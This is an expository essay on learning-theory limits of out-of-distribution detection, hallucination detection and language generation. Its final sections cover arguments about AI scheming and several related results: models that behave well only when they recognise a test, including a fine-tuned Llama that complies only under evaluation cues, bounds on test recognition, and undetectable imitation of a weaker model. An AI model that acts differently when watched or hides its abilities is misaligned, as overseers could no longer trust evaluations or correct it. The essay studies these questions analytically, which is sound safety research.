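Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Suppose the familiar inputs are all the whole numbers up to a billion except one, all equally common, and the only unfamiliar input is the missing number. After 1,000 familiar examples, the detector cannot tell which of the unseen numbers is missing. If it accepts unseen numbers, it will almost certainly accept the missing one, and if it rejects them, it will reject nearly every familiar input. Yet the missing number takes only about 30 bits to specify, and the class of possible rules, one for each missing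 number, has VC dimension 1. A learner that also saw unfamiliar examples would need only one of them to identify the missing number.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, used an infinite class of this kind to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough when some rule in the class makes no errors. They also let the learner determine when it has seen enough examples, instead of fixing the number in advance. Even then, the absence of overlap is not sufficient. Their results for several further assumptions, all without overlap, follow.

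| Further assumption | Learner decides when to stop | Number of examples fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs | Possible | Possible if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited, known size |
| Either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs have a smooth density, with known limits on how fast it changes | Possible | Possible if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited, known size |
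| The familiar inputs fill a convex region, in two or more dimensions | Impossible | Impossible |
| The same, and the familiar inputs also have a density | Possible | Impossible |

If unfamiliar inputs are always separated from familiar ones by a distance of more than τ, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. But this method can require an enormous number of examples. If the familiar inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 100, and τ is 1, covering the cube takes at least about 4 × 10^19 examples.

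A convex region has no dents or holes, so anything between two familiar inputs is also familiar. Convexity doesn't help if, for example, nearly all the familiar inputs lie on a circle. The shape spanned by any finite number of points on the circle touches it only at those points, so the detector learns almost nothing about the rest of the circle. This can't happen if the inputs have a density, because they then can't concentrate on the edge.

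Fang and colleagues show that if the only assumption is the absence of overlap, a fully connected neural network can learn the task exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with the usual 256 levels per colour, so a guarantee that depends on covering them all has no practical use.

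Fang and colleagues' other conditions are more realistic. If familiar inputs can come from only finitely many possible sources, detection is possible exactly when, for each source, a single available rule is close to the best achievable both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that could accompany them. Their theory also supports detection, under suitable conditions, when unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data in both content and style, as photographs do for a system trained on handwritten digits. They call it an open question whether detection is feasible when unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data, and Garov and Chaudhuri's result for smooth densities partly answers it.

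### Does an open world make hallucination inevitable?

Bowen Xu argues that errors are inevitable in an open world. He distinguishes false memorisation, where a model contradicts facts in its training data, from false generalisation, where it extends a pattern incorrectly. Developers can in principle correct false memorisation, since the facts are finite and known. He considers only false generalisation unavoidable, and illustrates it with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food every morning until the day the farmer kills it.

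The theorems on domain adaptation make part of this argument precise. They show that every learner fails on new inputs in some world, which may not be the actual one. Xu also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, but he grants that the world is at least partly stable, since otherwise no agent could adapt. That is already an assumption about future cases, and some ways of generalising may work much better than others if it holds.

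A modest version of his conclusion is hard to dispute. If a system has a 0.1% chance of error on each of 1,000 independent questions, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one error. Over a long enough period, an error is almost certain even if errors are rare.

Xu rejects using a second model to check the first, because the checker must also generalise to new cases and so can also fail. The results on OOD detection partly support this, since no detector works in every world. But an imperfect checker can still be useful, and the safeguard in the SimpleQA study removed many errors. Xu also rejects abstention, because a system that does not answer any question outside its records is no better than a database. A system with 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x in its records should be able to work out 1 × 2.

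This objection holds for arithmetic, where declining gives up an answer that known rules determine. It is weak for a birthday missing from the training data, where a guess is right about once in 365 times, so declining loses almost nothing. In the difficult cases between these two, a pattern in the training data suggests an answer, but the data do not show whether the pattern still holds.

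## Detecting falsehoods after seeing only true statements

Training text consists mostly of statements that people believed, and little of it is marked as false. A developer might hope to train a detector on such text to learn which statements are true and flag the rest. E. Mark Gold studied the underlying problem in language learning in 1967. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) explains that children constantly hear correct sentences but get few examples of incorrect ones. Gold asked when a learner in that position can work out the language.

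In Gold's setting, the learner has a list, possibly infinite, of candidate sets of statements, one of which is the set of all true statements. An opponent shows the learner true statements one at a time, in any order and with repetitions, as long as each true statement eventually appears. Nobody labels a falsehood or tells the learner whether its guesses are right. After each statement, the learner names a candidate set. It succeeds, which is called identification in the limit, if from some point on it always names the correct set.

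### A truth that no learner can identify

Suppose statement n says a certain machine will run for at least n hours. If the machine ever stops, only statements 1 to N are true, for some number N. If it never stops, every statement is true. No learner succeeds in all these cases.

The opponent first shows statement 1 repeatedly. If the learner never settles on the set {1}, it fails in the world where only statement 1 is true. Once the learner names that set, the opponent shows statement 2 repeatedly until the learner names {1, 2}, and so on. A learner that succeeds in every finite case therefore names one finite set after another. But the opponent then shows every statement, so the machine never stops, and the learner never settles on the right answer.

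*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) recounts Gold's theorem, which rules out success on any list of candidates that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. Removing a single candidate can be enough to make success possible. In the example, if the machine is certain to stop, "all statements" is no longer a candidate, and the learner can name the set that ends at the largest number shown so far. A learner that may name two candidates at once also succeeds in the example, by adding "all statements" to that guess, but it still can't determine whether the machine will stop.

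*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) cites Dana Angluin's result that if no learner can succeed on a list when an opponent chooses the examples, none can succeed when the examples are random and independent, even if a program can compute their probabilities.

Assuming that the truth is simple, computable or learnable does not help either. The candidates in the machine example have, on average, very short programs for their size, because describing one takes little more than writing down n. The whole class has VC dimension 1, like the cut-off rules on the number line, so it would be easy to learn from labelled examples. The obstacle is that true examples never exclude a candidate that is too large. Labelling statement 8 as false would exclude "all statements" and leave only seven candidates.

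### When true examples are enough

In 1980 Angluin showed that identification is possible exactly when every candidate has a tell-tale, a finite set of the candidate's statements that no strictly smaller candidate inside it fully contains. In the machine example, the set {1, …, n} has the tell-tale {n}. The candidate "all statements" has none, because any finite set of statements with largest number m also fits inside the smaller candidate {1, …, m}.

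If every candidate has a tell-tale, the learner can name the first candidate on the list that contains everything shown so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. A wrong candidate that lacks some true statement is ruled out when that statement appears. A wrong candidate that contains every true statement plus some falsehoods is never named, because its tell-tale includes a falsehood and the opponent never shows one. Only finitely many candidates come before the true one, so the learner eventually settles on it.

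This condition holds if the examples include negations, such as "the machine will not run for 8 hours", and exactly one statement in each pair of a statement and its negation is true. No candidate can then be a proper subset of another, because the larger one would have to contain both a statement and its negation. Every candidate therefore has a tell-tale, and the impossibility result no longer applies.

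Each person has only one birthday, so a text that gives the right date also rules out every other date. But a drug can have several side effects, so learning that it causes headaches doesn't rule out nausea. The learner would also need statements about which effects the drug does not have, and ordinary text contains few of these.

### Detection is as hard as identification

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies Gold's setting to hallucination. It treats a generator as the set of statements it can produce, and the generator hallucinates if any of these is false. A detector receives true examples, as before, and can check whether the generator can produce a given statement. After each example, the detector gives a verdict on whether the generator hallucinates, and it succeeds if, from some point on, all its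 verdicts are correct. The paper proves that a successful detector exists for a list of candidates exactly when a learner can identify the truth from that list.

An identifier can be turned into a detector. At step t, the detector takes the identifier's current guess and checks the first t statements in a fixed ordering of all statements. It reports a hallucination if the generator can produce any of these that the guess excludes. Once the identifier has settled on the truth, every hallucination the detector reports is real, and any false statement the generator can produce will eventually be among those checked.

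The other direction uses a detector to identify the truth. At step t, the procedure takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack a statement shown so far. It then runs a copy of the detector on each remaining candidate, treating the candidate as a generator's set of outputs, and picks the first one that the detector clears. The examples eventually eliminate every candidate that lacks a true statement. Candidates that contain the whole truth and some falsehoods always fit the examples, but the detector eventually flags them, so only the true set continues to pass both tests.

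The detector fails, for example, on a generator that can output every statement about the machine. This generator hallucinates if and only if the machine stops. The opponent shows statement 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, then statement 2 until the detector reports another, and so on forever. Every statement turns out to be true, but the detector reports a hallucination infinitely often.

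Karbasi and colleagues also say that no detector exists when candidate i is the set of all multiples of i. This is a mistake. Any candidate that contains i also contains all multiples of i, so {i} is a tell-tale for candidate i. The learner can name the greatest common divisor of the numbers shown. The mistake doesn't affect their theorem.

The impossibility arises when a detector must give a single verdict on infinitely many possible outputs. A detector that calls a statement false until the statement appears among the examples is eventually right about each one, whatever the list. If a generator has only finitely many possible outputs, a detector can report a hallucination until all of them have appeared, and it too is eventually right. Limiting the length of outputs makes their number finite and so removes the impossibility, but this detector would wrongly report hallucinations in nearly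 every truthful generator for an impractically long time.

### What labelled falsehoods add

Karbasi and colleagues then required the opponent to show every statement, true or false, with a correct label. This makes detection possible for every list. The detector checks whether the generator can produce any of the statements labelled false so far, and reports a hallucination if it can.

This detector never uses the list of candidates and only looks up labelled falsehoods. If a generator makes a million false statements, the detector does not flag it until someone labels one of them. The theorem therefore does not show that a detector can generalise from a limited number of labelled errors to new ones.

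An older theorem of Gold's shows that a learner given labelled examples can identify the truth on any list of candidate truths by enumeration. From some point on, the learner is right even about statements that nobody has labelled yet. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) proves that a learner given only true examples can also identify every truth on the list if it may ask whether statements of its choice are true. The number of steps it needs then depends on the truth but not on the order of the examples.

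The labels must identify which statements are false. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see pairs of statements and know only that one is true and the other false. Suppose the true statements are either all the even numbers or all the odd numbers. A single true example shows which, but the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on fit both cases, however many the learner sees. With error-free data, learners can identify fewer truths from such pairs than from true examples alone.

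Mistakes in the data can reverse this order. When exactly one statement is false and a single falsehood may appear among the true examples, the opponent can show every statement, and the learner cannot tell which one is false. Every correct pair, however, contains the false statement, so a learner given pairs can find it despite any finite number of bad pairs. If the number of bad pairs can grow without limit, even extremely slowly, the opponent can make any two candidates indistinguishable.

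### Producing new truths without knowing the truth

A generator has an easier task than a detector because it can keep to safe statements. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's setting but asked the learner to output a new true statement at each step instead of naming the true set. They proved that one algorithm, without any labelled falsehoods, eventually stops making errors for every list of infinite candidate sets.

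In their algorithm, a candidate is critical if it contains every statement shown so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. Each critical candidate is therefore a subset of the critical ones before it. The true set eventually becomes critical and stays so, because each earlier candidate that doesn't contain it is eventually ruled out by a shown statement it lacks. At step t, the generator takes the last critical candidate among the first t and outputs a new member of it. From some point on, that candidate is either the true set or a subset of it, so every output is true, but the generator gets no signal that it has reached this point.

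The list is essential. Suppose the truth can be any infinite computable set of numbers, and the generator is a program that always halts. An opponent can show it a number, declare its output false, show the next larger number not yet declared false, and repeat. The numbers shown form an infinite computable set that contains none of the generator's outputs. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for generators that need not be programs. For some collections too large to put in any list, an opponent can prevent any given generator from ever producing a true statement. For others, a generator can succeed if it is allowed to keep making errors at a certain rate, but not at any lower rate.

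### The cost in breadth

A generator can avoid errors by producing only a small part of the truth. Suppose the truth is either all whole numbers or the numbers up to some n together with all perfect squares. A generator that outputs only new squares is never wrong. But if the truth is all whole numbers, it covers a vanishing share of them, since only 1,000 of the first million are squares.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if no learner can identify the truth from true examples, no generator can achieve complete coverage, which means eventually producing all the unseen truths and nothing else. Their proof applies to generators for which a program can decide whether a given text is a possible output, including models that write one token at a time. Complete coverage is possible for every list if the generator also sees labelled falsehoods. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) also proved, in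 *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, that validity and breadth inherently conflict.

Partial coverage is much easier. In the example, the generator can output the smallest unused number whenever it sees a new non-square, and a new square otherwise. If the true non-squares stop at n, it sees at most n of them, so it makes at most n errors. If all numbers are true, it outputs about half of them before the opponent shows them.

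Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, proved that one algorithm achieves this share for every list. It produces at least half of the true statements in the long run, measured along any fixed ordering of them, up from 1/8 in their earlier work. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the opponent can always show about half the statements first. If the opponent only ever shows a share α of the true statements, the algorithm still stops making errors and produces at least a share α/2 of all true statements.

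An average coverage of one half can still leave large gaps. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) requires good coverage in every sufficiently large stretch of the ordering, so a generator cannot make up for neglecting one region by covering another. Under this requirement, the best possible guarantee for some lists is zero. Language models represent texts as points in a space with many dimensions, and in two or more dimensions, a generator that achieves the best coverage of one possible truth may have to cover another less well.

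### Success without a deadline

All these guarantees ensure that the errors stop eventually, but not by any particular time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the difficulty with two candidates, one containing all strings and the other only those of even length. A learner can name the even-length candidate until an odd-length string appears, then switch, and this succeeds in the limit. But no fixed number of examples is enough, because the opponent can withhold odd-length strings indefinitely. For generation from a finite list of candidates, a fixed number of examples is enough. In this case the generator can output even-length strings from the start, because both candidates contain them.

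Kalavasis and colleagues found that when examples are drawn at random, the chance of failing to generate correctly can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows. But the rate depends on the source of the examples, which is unknown, so a developer can't use this result to work out how many to collect.

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) gives each true statement a deadline and counts it only if the generator produces it in time. For some lists, a generator that eventually stops making errors cannot guarantee coverage above zero, whatever the deadlines. In the example with squares, this happens because the generator must eventually stop guessing other numbers while the opponent shows only squares, and the opponent can continue until most of the other numbers' deadlines have passed. A generator that keeps guessing, but at a rate that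 falls to zero, can still cover half the true statements on time. This requires deadlines that grow faster than linearly with a statement's position in the ordering.

The amount of computation required is a separate gap. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm only needs to check whether given statements belong to given candidates, but nothing limits how many checks it makes in practice. Charikar and Pabbaraju considered generators that need a number of examples that depends on the truth but not on the order in which the opponent shows the examples. Such generators exist for every list of candidates, but no algorithm limited to these checks can achieve this in general, even for lists of two candidates.

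### Allowing a small error rate

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) studied whether a learner can reach a low hallucination rate, instead of whether it eventually stops making errors. Their training examples are random, independent and true. They began by proving that a learner can fail even when it has to choose between only two models, one that outputs random numbers between 0 and 0.5 and another that outputs random numbers between 0.5 and 1.

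In one world, every number in the lower half of the range from 0 to 1 is true, along with a huge but finite random selection from the upper half. The other world swaps the two halves. In both, the training source draws from each half equally often, so the examples are spread evenly over the range and look the same unless some number appears twice. But the model for the lower half is always right in the first world and always wrong in the second. In at least one world, the learner picks the wrong model with probability above 1/3, however many examples it sees, if the finite selection is large enough.

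This result applies only to learners that must pick one of the models they are given. A learner that can output any model could repeat its training examples and never hallucinate. To produce new statements as well, it needs an assumption about which statements are true. Wu and colleagues assumed that the set of true statements belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension d. Keeping the hallucination rate below ε then takes at most d/ε unlabeled examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

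Their learner keeps every set in the class that contains all the examples. It then looks for models that would have a low hallucination rate whichever of these sets is the true one, and picks the most informative, for example the one most likely to output something outside the training data. The search covers all possible models, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is not computationally efficient.

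The machine example has VC dimension 1, so generation works there even though identification and detection are impossible. A model can output any number up to the largest in its training data, including numbers it has not seen, and never be wrong. After 460 random examples, there is a 99% chance that at most 1% of the source's output is above that largest number.

The same assumption gives little help with unrelated facts, such as the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. The class of possible tables of a million birthdays has a VC dimension of at least a million, because whether one person was born on a given date doesn't depend on anyone else's birthday. A small class is also not enough if the learner must choose from given models. Suppose there are two possible sets of true statements, each with 100 statements, and they share only one. If the training data repeat the shared statement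 and each available model produces the statements in one set equally often, whichever model the learner chooses will be wrong 99% of the time in one of the two worlds.

### Human feedback as a source of labelled errors

Developers obtain labelled errors by asking people to rate a model's outputs, and then train the model on these ratings. Karbasi and colleagues show that true examples alone can leave a detector without the information it needs. They argue that their theorems support the developers' practice and show that expert feedback is "fundamentally necessary", but the missing information need not come from experts. A proof checker can label false proofs, and a true statement can itself rule out falsehoods, as a person's correct birthday rules out every other date.

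Their positive theorem only weakly supports human feedback, because it assumes that people eventually label at least one false output from every generator that hallucinates. PAC learning gives a better argument, with a known sample size instead of a guarantee in the limit. If people label a random sample of a model's own outputs, the detector learns from the same distribution it will have to judge. If one of about a million possible detectors is perfect, the earlier figure of about 1,850 examples then applies to labelled outputs. Estimating the error rate takes fewer labels. If reviewers find no errors in 460 random outputs, they can be 99% confident that the model's error rate is below 1%.

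The guarantee no longer holds when the model or its users' questions change. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends training a detector on one data set and testing it on another.

The labels also have to mean what the theorem assumes. The labelling instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) count an answer as a hallucination if it contradicts the reference answer or itself, or gets a specific checkable detail wrong. An answer that is wrong but vague does not count. A detector trained on these labels learns to find this kind of error and may miss other false statements. Reviewers may also label invented references as true because they cannot check them, and collecting more labels from the same reviewers will not correct this.

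## Inferring a system's aims from its behaviour

Even perfect labels cover only the answers that a model has already given. People often try to predict what it will do in new situations by inferring its aims. Researchers call a model aligned if it acts as people intend, and misaligned if it does not. There are several arguments that no amount of observed behaviour can reveal a system's aims. Each starts from hypotheses that fit the same data, but requiring the true hypothesis to be simple affects these arguments very differently.

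### Infinitely many misaligned rules

The philosopher Marcus Arvan published one such argument in the journal *AI & Society* in 2024, and summarised it for general readers in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). There he compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit all the data from before that date, and any later date gives another such rule. So for every aligned rule, infinitely many misaligned rules fit the same evidence. Arvan concludes that no test can show which rule a model has learned, and that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment.

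He is right that a finite number of tests cannot prove which rule a model follows. But his conclusion about probability needs a further premise, because the number of hypotheses does not determine how probable they are. The hypotheses in an infinite list cannot all be equally probable, and the misaligned ones may have very little probability in total.

For example, suppose the rule "tell the truth until day n, then lie" has 1/(1,000n(n + 1)) times the weight of "always tell the truth". The fractions 1/(n(n + 1)) sum to 1, so the infinitely many rules that switch to lying together have a thousandth of the honest rule's weight. After 1,000 days without a lie, only the rules with later dates remain, and together they have about a millionth of the honest rule's weight. Infinitely many misaligned rules still fit the data, but the evidence against them as a group keeps growing. Weighting rules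 by simplicity, as Lattimore and Hutter did, has a similar effect, because a program that switches on a particular date has to specify that date.

A real network can represent only finitely many functions, so it is at least possible to give them all equal probability. Arvan puts the size of ChatGPT at about 1.75 trillion parameters, which at 16 bits each allow up to 2^(28 trillion) functions. But giving equal probability to every function that fits the observed behaviour repeats Wolpert's assumption. The same reasoning would make it almost certain that gravity will fail one day, because there are infinitely many dates on which it might stop and only one theory on which it never does.

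A defender of the argument can reply that even if nature is simple, training neural networks is complicated and has unintended effects. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what training tends to produce, and the number of rules that fit the data does not support it.

A rule's simplicity also depends on the language it is stated in. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. In a language whose basic terms are "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention a date. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, argues that the complexity of a theory's assumptions and direct measurement must be defined together. This gives a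 reason to prefer "green", since a person can check an emerald's colour without knowing the date. For a neural network, the relevant language is whatever its design and training make easy to represent, and only experiments can show which rules are simple in that language.

Arvan's remedy is to manage AI systems as societies manage people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. If the argument were sound, it would count against this remedy too, because the same evidence fits both the hypothesis that a system responds to incentives and the hypothesis that it does so only until 2030.

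Rejecting the argument does not show that a model is aligned. A preference for simple rules gives little weight to rules with arbitrary dates, but the rule "say whatever the testers approve of" contains no date, is short, and fits the tests as well as honesty does.

### Are there more ways to be a schemer?

A more careful counting argument is about goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines schemers as models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that performs well for other reasons needs a much more specific goal, one close to what the training rewards. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that would do well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

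Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so unless there is reason to think training avoids them all, scheming deserves substantial weight as a possibility. He estimated the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than a human and has learned from varied, lengthy real-world tasks.

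Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network overfits if it matches its training examples but fails on new ones. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit. They give the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. If every function that fits the 992 examples were equally likely, the chance of getting even half of the other problems right would be about 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on these problems do generalise.

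Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-back data. These networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks and still produced one with 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

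Belrose and Pope attribute the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how the outcomes are divided. If the outcomes are "scheming" and "not scheming", each gets 50%. If they are individual goals, scheming gets nearly all the probability. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

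Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope with an analogy in the comments on their essay. Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing else should think it fairly likely that he went to a Chinese restaurant. Suppose Bob also played golf the previous week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have given the wrong answer about his leisure, but this is hardly a reason to be confident that he avoided Chinese food. Similarly, the failure of counting to predict overfitting does not make scheming improbable. To show that scheming is improbable, Belrose and Pope would need evidence that training specifically disfavours schemers.

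They do offer some evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. Carlsmith considers this kind of evidence much more interesting than the merits of the indifference principle, and says it could easily outweigh a counting argument.

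The safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that the parody should count programs rather than functions. If every string of 20 bits is a program, and the computer ignores any bits it doesn't need, then a function that needs 8 bits has 2^12 = 4,096 programs, while one that needs 18 bits has four. Counting programs therefore favours simple functions and predicts that networks will generalise.

Hubinger then applied this count to goals, assuming that schemers and aligned models are otherwise the same. Suppose it takes 30 bits to specify an aligned goal but only 20 to make a goal long-term, and every long-term goal leads to scheming. Schemers then have 2^10, or about a thousand, times as many programs as aligned models, even if fully specifying any one schemer's goal takes 40 bits. If an aligned goal took only 15 bits, aligned models would outnumber schemers by 32 to 1. Nobody has measured these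 quantities in a real network.

A co-author of the essay replied that deep learning does not meaningfully resemble a random choice of programs, so nothing about real networks follows from this count. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges objects similarly to a wider range of predictions of disaster, comparing them with the creationist argument that random mutation could never produce a working protein. Evolution can adapt existing proteins instead of building each one from nothing. The proteins for seeing red and green, for instance, are about 96% alike. Developers likewise start with human text and existing models rather than picking a mind at random from all possible ones. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still produce something dangerous.

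Belrose and Pope have shown that counting the functions that fit the training data does not reveal which one a network learns. Their 0.1% estimate for scheming needs more support than this. Testing a network on new examples from the same source exposes overfitting, but a schemer would pass such tests because passing them serves its goal. The success of neural networks in tests is therefore strong evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming.

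### Systems that behave well only when tested

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this difficulty into a theorem. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does, given everything it has seen so far. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Testers see the system's behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
- A system's policy may depend on cues that are correlated with being in a test.
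- Two of the possible policies agree in all the tested situations and differ in others.

Under these assumptions, no test of this kind can determine which of the two policies the system has, however the results are analysed. In every tested situation, both policies give each action the same probability, so every possible set of test results is equally likely under both.

The last assumption nearly states the conclusion, and the proof would also work for a system that has no concept of a test. Cues matter because they offer a realistic way for that assumption to be true. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a robot that must cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping on lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. One policy always avoids the lava, while another stays on the safe path when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous short cut. Both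 pass all 1,000 tests and would pass another thousand of the same kind.

Unlike Arvan's infinitely many rules, this rival is hard to dismiss as complicated, because it consists of two ordinary routes and a check for guardrails. Both policies are computable, neither involves a contradiction, and a class containing only these two has VC dimension 1. The tester is in the same position as the learner that sees answers only for odd numbers.

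Weighting policies by simplicity can still favour the safe one, but clean tests can't add to its advantage over a policy that is safe only in tests. Suppose that, before testing, a developer assigns a 50% probability to a model always behaving well, 5% to it behaving well only in tests, and 45% to it misbehaving in 1% of all situations, including tests. After 1,000 clean tests, the third possibility is practically ruled out. The probability that the model always behaves well has risen to 91%, and the probability that it behaves well only in tests has risen to 9%. The ratio between them is still ten to one, and more clean tests would not change it.

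The theorem therefore matters in practice only when the rival explanation was plausible before testing began. A model that misbehaves only in response to one arbitrary 500-word sentence would also pass most tests, but there is no particular reason to expect such a model. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is more plausible, because a capable model may well have learned to recognise tests anyway, and training rewards good behaviour in the situations that trainers can see.

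Santos-Grueiro showed that ordinary training can produce such a model. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when the prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation and to behave differently on equivalent prompts without one. This shows that such models can exist, but not that they arise unintentionally. Hubinger cited related experiments of his own, in which deliberately implanted deceptive behaviour survived later training in large models, though not in small ones. A critic replied that this was very little evidence about whether deception would develop naturally, and Hubinger agreed that the evidence was not definitive.

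The robot's dangerous policy is easy to detect by testing it on layouts sampled from real use. If half of those layouts lack guardrails, ten random ones would expose the policy with a probability of over 99.9%. In general, if tests are sampled from real use and the system cannot tell that it is being tested, a few hundred clean results are good evidence that misbehaviour is rare, just as when reviewers label a random sample of outputs. Misbehaviour that depends on a rare opportunity remains a problem. Arvan makes a stronger point when he notes that no safety test has put a language model in actual control of critical infrastructure. A model that would misbehave only in that position would pass any number of tests sampled from ordinary use.

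### How well can a model recognise a test?

How far behaviour in use can depart from behaviour in tests is limited by how well the system could tell the two apart. Santos-Grueiro proves that the difference between the two distributions of behaviour is at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information that the system's observations carry about which situation it is in. (The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.)

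A simpler bound follows from the same idea. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and some behaviour is 20 percentage points more frequent in use. An onlooker who guessed "use" whenever that behaviour occurred and "test" otherwise would be right 60% of the time. That guess depends only on the system's behaviour, which depends only on what the system observes. So if the best possible guess from those observations is right 60% of the time, no behaviour can differ in frequency by more than 20 points between tests and use. The formula √(2I) gives almost the same figure in this case.

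| Accuracy of the best possible guess | Largest possible difference in behaviour |
|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 0 points |
| 51% | 2 points |
| 60% | 20 points |
| 75% | 50 points |
| 90% | 80 points |

A model that never misbehaves in tests could therefore misbehave in up to half of real cases if tests are recognisable 75% of the time. To limit misbehaviour to 2% of real cases, developers would have to make tests almost impossible to recognise. The table shows only what is possible, and most systems that could distinguish a test from real use may behave the same way in both.

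Measuring how often a model recognises tests doesn't supply the number that this bound needs, because the measured rate is only a minimum. A researcher can ask a model whether it is in a test and count the correct answers, but the model may notice cues that it does not report. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general result that a system able to tell two inputs apart can always respond as if it could not. A system without that ability has to respond to both inputs in the same way, and an evaluator who sees the difference between them will notice. Tests of behaviour can therefore establish that a model draws a distinction, but not that it lacks the ability to draw it.

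An evaluator who relies on behaviour alone therefore cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. According to Mahran, questioning the model harder does not help. Adding a monitor improves the evaluation only if it can distinguish inputs that none of the other monitors can. But the theorem assumes that a system can produce any response that its perceptions allow, and does not address whether it could work out what that response should be. An evaluator may still be able to detect an imperfect imitation.

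Both results concern evidence from behaviour. A developer who can also inspect a model's internal states might be able to distinguish two systems that behave identically in every test.

### Every explanation of a choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even knowing everything a person would do in every possible situation would not reveal what the person wants.

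Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from the person's actions in order to help achieve them. They represent goals by a reward function, which scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1. A planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward.

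Suppose Ana orders cake whenever she visits a café and later says she regrets it. Most people would conclude that she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation. Three much cruder explanations also fit everything she does.

| Explanation | What Ana wants (reward) | How she chooses (planner) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward |
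| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed list of actions, whatever the reward |

On the fully rational account, she wants both to order cake and to regret it. On the anti-rational account, she hates everything she does and always fails to get what she wants. On the indifferent account, she has no preferences. Any reward function fits her behaviour, since an indifferent planner produces the same policy from every one.

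A preference for simple hypotheses was a way around the no-free-lunch theorem, but it fails here. Any explanation that fits produces Ana's policy when its planner is applied to its reward. The instruction to do this is short, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three crude explanations consists of the policy and a short instruction, such as "give 1 point to whatever the policy does", so none of them is much longer than that program. All three are therefore within a small number of bits of the shortest, and so simplest, possible explanation.

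The same reasoning applies to reversing a person's goals. If a planner and a reward together explain Ana's behaviour, so does the reversed reward paired with a planner that undoes the reversal before using the reward. Therefore, for every explanation of her behaviour, there is another, only a few bits longer, in which she wants the exact opposite.

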